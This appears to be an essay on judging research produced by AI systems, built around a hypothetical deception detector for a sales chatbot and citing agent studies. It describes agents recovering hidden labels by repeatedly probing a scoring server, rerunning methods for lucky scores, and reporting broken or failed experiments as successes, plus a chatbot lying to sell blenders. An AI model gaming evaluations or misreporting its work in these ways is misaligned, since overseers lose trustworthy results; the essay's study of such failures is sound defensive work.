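If all five premises are true, a result that meets the criterion is good evidence, whether a person or a machine produced it. The premises often fail in human research too, as the undeclared outcome changes in medical trials show, and AI mostly changes how easily each one fails.

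Suppose a company worries that its chatbot sometimes deceives customers, and asks an AI research system to invent deception detectors. Each detector is a program that reads one of the chatbot's answers and labels it honest or deceptive. The company counts an answer as deceptive if it contradicts what the chatbot says when someone asks the same question neutrally. For example, the chatbot might normally say that a blender will break in the dishwasher, but call it dishwasher-safe when it is instructed to sell blenders.

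### One criterion in three forms

The company collects 400 answers, half of them deceptive, and does not show them to the research system. A detector that guesses at random will label 200 correctly on average, and at least 217 about 5% of the time. The company therefore sets the pass mark at 217.

A preregistration of this plan would be a dated entry naming one detector, the set of 400 answers, the pass mark and a rule that unreadable output counts as an error. For a registered report, reviewers would assess the same plan before anyone ran the detector. A reviewer might object that a detector with 217 correct labels is useless in practice because it is wrong about the other 183 answers. She might also notice that the deceptive answers are longer because they are mostly sales pitches, so a program that only counted words could pass.

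As a test suite, the criterion would be a program that runs the detector on the hidden answers and ends with a line such as:

`assert correct_labels >= 217`

The company could add tests for particular cases. One might require that a detector never change an answer's label when the answer is reworded, and another that it not label an innocent mistake deceptive. The suite could check hundreds of detectors in an afternoon, which no group of reviewers could do. But unlike the leap-year tests, the line above depends on a sample, so a worthless detector can pass it by luck.

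| Problem | Preregistration | Registered report | Test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone lowers the pass mark after seeing the score | Caught if a reader compares the plan with the paper | Caught if the stage 2 reviewers compare them | Prevented if the research system cannot edit the tests |
| Deceptive answers are longer, so counting words works | Missed | Caught if a reviewer notices | Missed unless someone wrote a test for it |
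| The system tried 199 other detectors first | Caught only if the plan has to list them | Caught only if the reviewers ask and get a true answer | Caught if the program counts submissions |
| The detector fails and nobody mentions it | Visible if the registry is public | Published | Missed unless someone publishes the log |

### Criteria that cannot decide anything

An AI system can write its own criteria, but they may be poor. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline of six AI agents for taking machine learning projects from an idea to a finished paper. Before each experiment, one agent wrote the hypotheses and named the datasets, metrics and baselines (existing methods for comparison). Trehan and Chopra tried four ideas, and three failed during the experiments or evaluation.

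One failed project compared a new planning method with a baseline in a simple game about crossing a frozen lake. Both methods avoided disaster almost perfectly, so the experiment could not have shown which was better. It was also run only once, which would not have been enough even in a harder game. In another project, the agents rebuilt a published baseline but fed it dummy rewards of zero, so it learned almost nothing and scored 95% below its established level. The system still reported that its new method had matched the baseline and that the hypothesis was validated.

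Both experiments had a hypothesis and a metric beforehand, but no check that a good method would pass and a bad one would fail. Programmers make part of this check when they watch a new test fail before writing the code. The company could similarly confirm that random guessing and word counting fail its test, and that a careful person who can see the chatbot's neutral answers passes.

Four projects are too few to show how common these mistakes are. The pipeline also ran on models from 2025, and newer models should make fewer of these mistakes. But a system that writes its own criterion can write an easy one, so the company has good reason to write the criterion itself.

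### Deception scored on fixed benchmarks

In two projects on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, people chose the measure and AI agents searched for methods. In the one closer to the company's problem, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models. One was deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false.

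For each kind, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmark scores. The result on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the fractions from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore could not succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting another.

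The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This gives the company a reason to test detectors on several kinds of deception, such as false medical reassurance and false sales claims.

A second criterion was much weaker. To guard against damage to the model's other abilities, Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for the model's new score on general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lay entirely below the interval for its old score. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score could fall by about 11 points without triggering a rejection. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge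 that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

Any rule that accepts a method unless harm is statistically significant becomes easier to pass as the test gets smaller. A better rule would require enough data to rule out a loss of more than, say, three points. Writing the rule in advance did not prevent this mistake, although a stage 1 reviewer might have.

### The standard expected of an employee

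Benchmarks leave out much of what makes research good. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, therefore tested models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard in November, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A company that judged the models by that index alone could overestimate how useful their work would be.

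*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in October, in which work by the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied an average of 65% of the items Epoch would judge an employee on. Hong and colleagues count this as a failure because a person would still have to find and correct the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

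The research system could make the same mistake by cutting off the chatbot's answers and reporting that the chatbot is evasive. A test that only counts correct labels would not reveal this, but someone grading the whole study would probably notice it. Hand grading takes more work and relies on the grader's judgement, so it is better kept for a few promising detectors than used on all 200.

Epoch's scores also depend on which tasks it keeps. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the number of tasks in October as 11. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. They disclosed the change, and it makes sense if the aim is to track tasks that AI cannot yet do. But dropping a task that models pass lowers their average, so the scores do not measure how much of Epoch's work AI could take over.

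### Ways to pass that nobody predicted

In the other Anthropic project, the agents could learn from the data that determined their score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning older methods.

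Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers from the agents' working environment. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a separate computer, which returned a score each time. Some agents used the scores to recover the answers by changing one uncertain prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. If the company returned an exact score for every submission, its research system could learn all 400 labels this way in about 400 submissions. A detector that only stored those labels would then score 100%.

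Agents also trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to do best and used it to train the next generation. On mathematics problems they noticed that the most common answer was often right, and on coding problems they ran the programs to see which worked. These last two methods got the right labels without solving the problem of learning from a weak teacher, much like the agents that passed every browser test without building the library. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others.

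Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test the agents' ideas on separate datasets. They did this with two methods from the main task, which concerned preferences between chat responses. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding, but the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been due to chance.

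Chen and colleagues kept the test questions from their agents. Each agent submitted a trained model, which a separate program scored. The operating system blocked access to the final benchmark, so the protection did not rely on agents following instructions. This unseen benchmark mattered because the agents still saw their scores on the others.

### The arithmetic of cheap attempts

Suppose the research system invents 200 detectors that only guess. Each has a 5% chance of reaching the pass mark of 217 correct labels, so about ten will pass. If the company tests those ten on 400 fresh answers with the same pass mark, on average 0.5 of them will pass again. The system may also have found five detectors that work, each with an 80% chance of passing each test.

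| | Proposed | Expected to pass the first test | Expected to pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless detectors | 200 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Working detectors | 5 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Share that work | 2% | 29% | 86% |

One success is therefore weak evidence when attempts are easy to make. A second success is much stronger evidence but not conclusive, because there is still a 39% chance that at least one of the 200 worthless detectors passes both tests. The second test also rejects some detectors that work.

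A higher pass mark would help too. The best of 200 detectors that only guessed would typically get about 57% of the labels right, and the chance that any of them reached 60% is under 1%. But a higher mark works here only because guessing is so much worse than a useful detector. If the company already had a detector that was right 80% of the time and wanted a slightly better one, luck could again produce an apparent improvement.

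The calculation assumes that the company knows about all 200 attempts. If it saw only the successful one, it might think the system had made a single attempt. Coding agents often present lucky results as findings, so the company should not rely on the system to report the number. A program that scores every submission can count them automatically, which is easier than persuading laboratories around the world to file their hypotheses in a shared repository.

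The count should include repeated runs. Chen and colleagues searched the records of 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try for a better score, and one agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If the research system tested each worthless detector on three separate samples and kept the best score, about 29 would pass the first test instead of ten.

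Selection also complicates the comparison between Chen and colleagues' agents and human researchers. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents' result was the highest of roughly 150 scores, while people supplied only about four ideas per failure and could not revise them. Even if every method were equally good, the highest of 150 noisy scores would usually beat the highest of four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

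Their evidence that the methods work at all is stronger. They used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen one in simulated conversations designed to provoke the misbehaviour. Those conversations played no part in the selection, and the chosen methods reduced the misbehaviour in almost every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the conversations, so any blind spot it had would affect every result. Anthropic accepts in its summary that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

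Fresh data also need to be free of the shortcuts that worked on the old data. If the deceptive answers are longer in both of the company's samples, a detector that counts words will pass on both. Wen and colleagues found that some of the shortcuts on mathematics and coding still worked on harder questions from the same fields. The company's second sample should therefore come from a different setting or a different chatbot, as in the proposal to register a procedure and run it on the next model released.

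### Who makes the comparison

In medicine, comparing papers with registry entries is slow work that journals have often left to outsiders. An automated research system can make the comparison a condition of getting a score. In Chen and colleagues' system, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before training began. The system then froze the text and reused it word for word when the results came in. A second AI model compared the paper with the code and rejected any method whose code did something materially different. The scoring program scored only methods that had passed this check.

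This is stricter than most preregistration, because a deviation stops the study even if no reader notices it. It still relies on an AI model to recognise deviations, and models have a mixed record at checking research. In Trehan and Chopra's frozen-lake project, the agents replaced the proposed planning method with a simpler one when training took too long, and the evaluation agent reported the change. In other cases the evaluation repeated claims of success because it relied on the agents' own summaries and did not examine the raw output.

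Checks are more reliable when they go back to the output files. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's. They kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. A ledger like this can show that a detector got 230 labels right, but the company would also need a dated record of the criterion to show that the pass mark was 217 from the start.

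### When the surprise is the discovery

The most serious objection is that researchers at an early stage often do not know what to measure. Much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, is at that stage. A fixed criterion can reject the most valuable result because nobody expected it. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern with five-fold symmetry that the accepted theory ruled out for crystals. A test that accepted only the known symmetries would have classed his result as an error. Other scientists were hostile for years, but he had found a new kind of ordered material, the quasicrystal, and he won a Nobel Prize 29 years after his observation.

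Trehan and Chopra's one successful project is a smaller example that is close to the company's problem. It aimed to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The detector would give a model the same prompt several times and measure how much the answers varied in meaning, on the theory that a jailbreak creates a conflict that makes the answers inconsistent. The first hypothesis set a numerical margin by which the detector should beat a simpler measure of consistency.

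After the detector failed, the pipeline replaced its original hypotheses, which had numerical targets, with new ones about why the method did not work. It found that well-trained models often refused harmful requests in nearly the same words each time, so the detector classed those requests as safe. The pipeline would not have found this if it had stopped when the detector missed its target. A conference for research by AI systems accepted the resulting paper, one of 48 chosen from 254 submissions.

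Fixed criteria may also affect which questions people ask. Bisht and colleagues warn of the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by almost 5%. Chen and colleagues concede that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Requiring a detailed plan for every step could make things worse, because Wen and colleagues' agents did better without a prescribed workflow and wasted effort when they had to commit to specific ideas at the start.

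These are good reasons not to require a fixed criterion before exploring or publishing, but weaker reasons for accepting a surprise as established. Suppose all 200 detectors fail, but the research system finds that the chatbot's deceptive answers vary less than its honest ones when someone repeats the question. The company should keep this finding and label it exploratory. It can then write a new criterion, such as a minimum difference in variation, and test it once on fresh answers from another setting. This loses the company a little time if the pattern is real, but if the system found the pattern only because it looked at hundreds of them, the pattern will probably fail the new test.

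The jailbreak project partly did this. One of its new hypotheses was that the detector would do worse than simple measures on the benchmark where it had already failed, so confirming that hypothesis added little. Another was that the detector would fail in the same way on a different benchmark, which is closer to a fresh test.

A criterion can also leave the method open. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique that would match the improvement from a recent human paper the models had never seen. The target improvement was fixed, but the agents could use any technique. The best attempt achieved 15% of the target, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. An unexpected technique could have passed this test if its benefit had appeared in the chosen measure.

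A fresh test is harder to arrange when the behaviour is rare or appears only after days of work. It also cannot correct a mistaken idea of what to look for. The company's definition compares what the chatbot tells customers with what it says when asked neutrally, so a chatbot that tells the same lie both times counts as honest. A detector could pass any number of fresh tests based on that definition and still miss every such lie. To write a better test, the company would have to find out what the chatbot really knows. Chen and colleagues list this task among the alignment problems that are hard to supervise.
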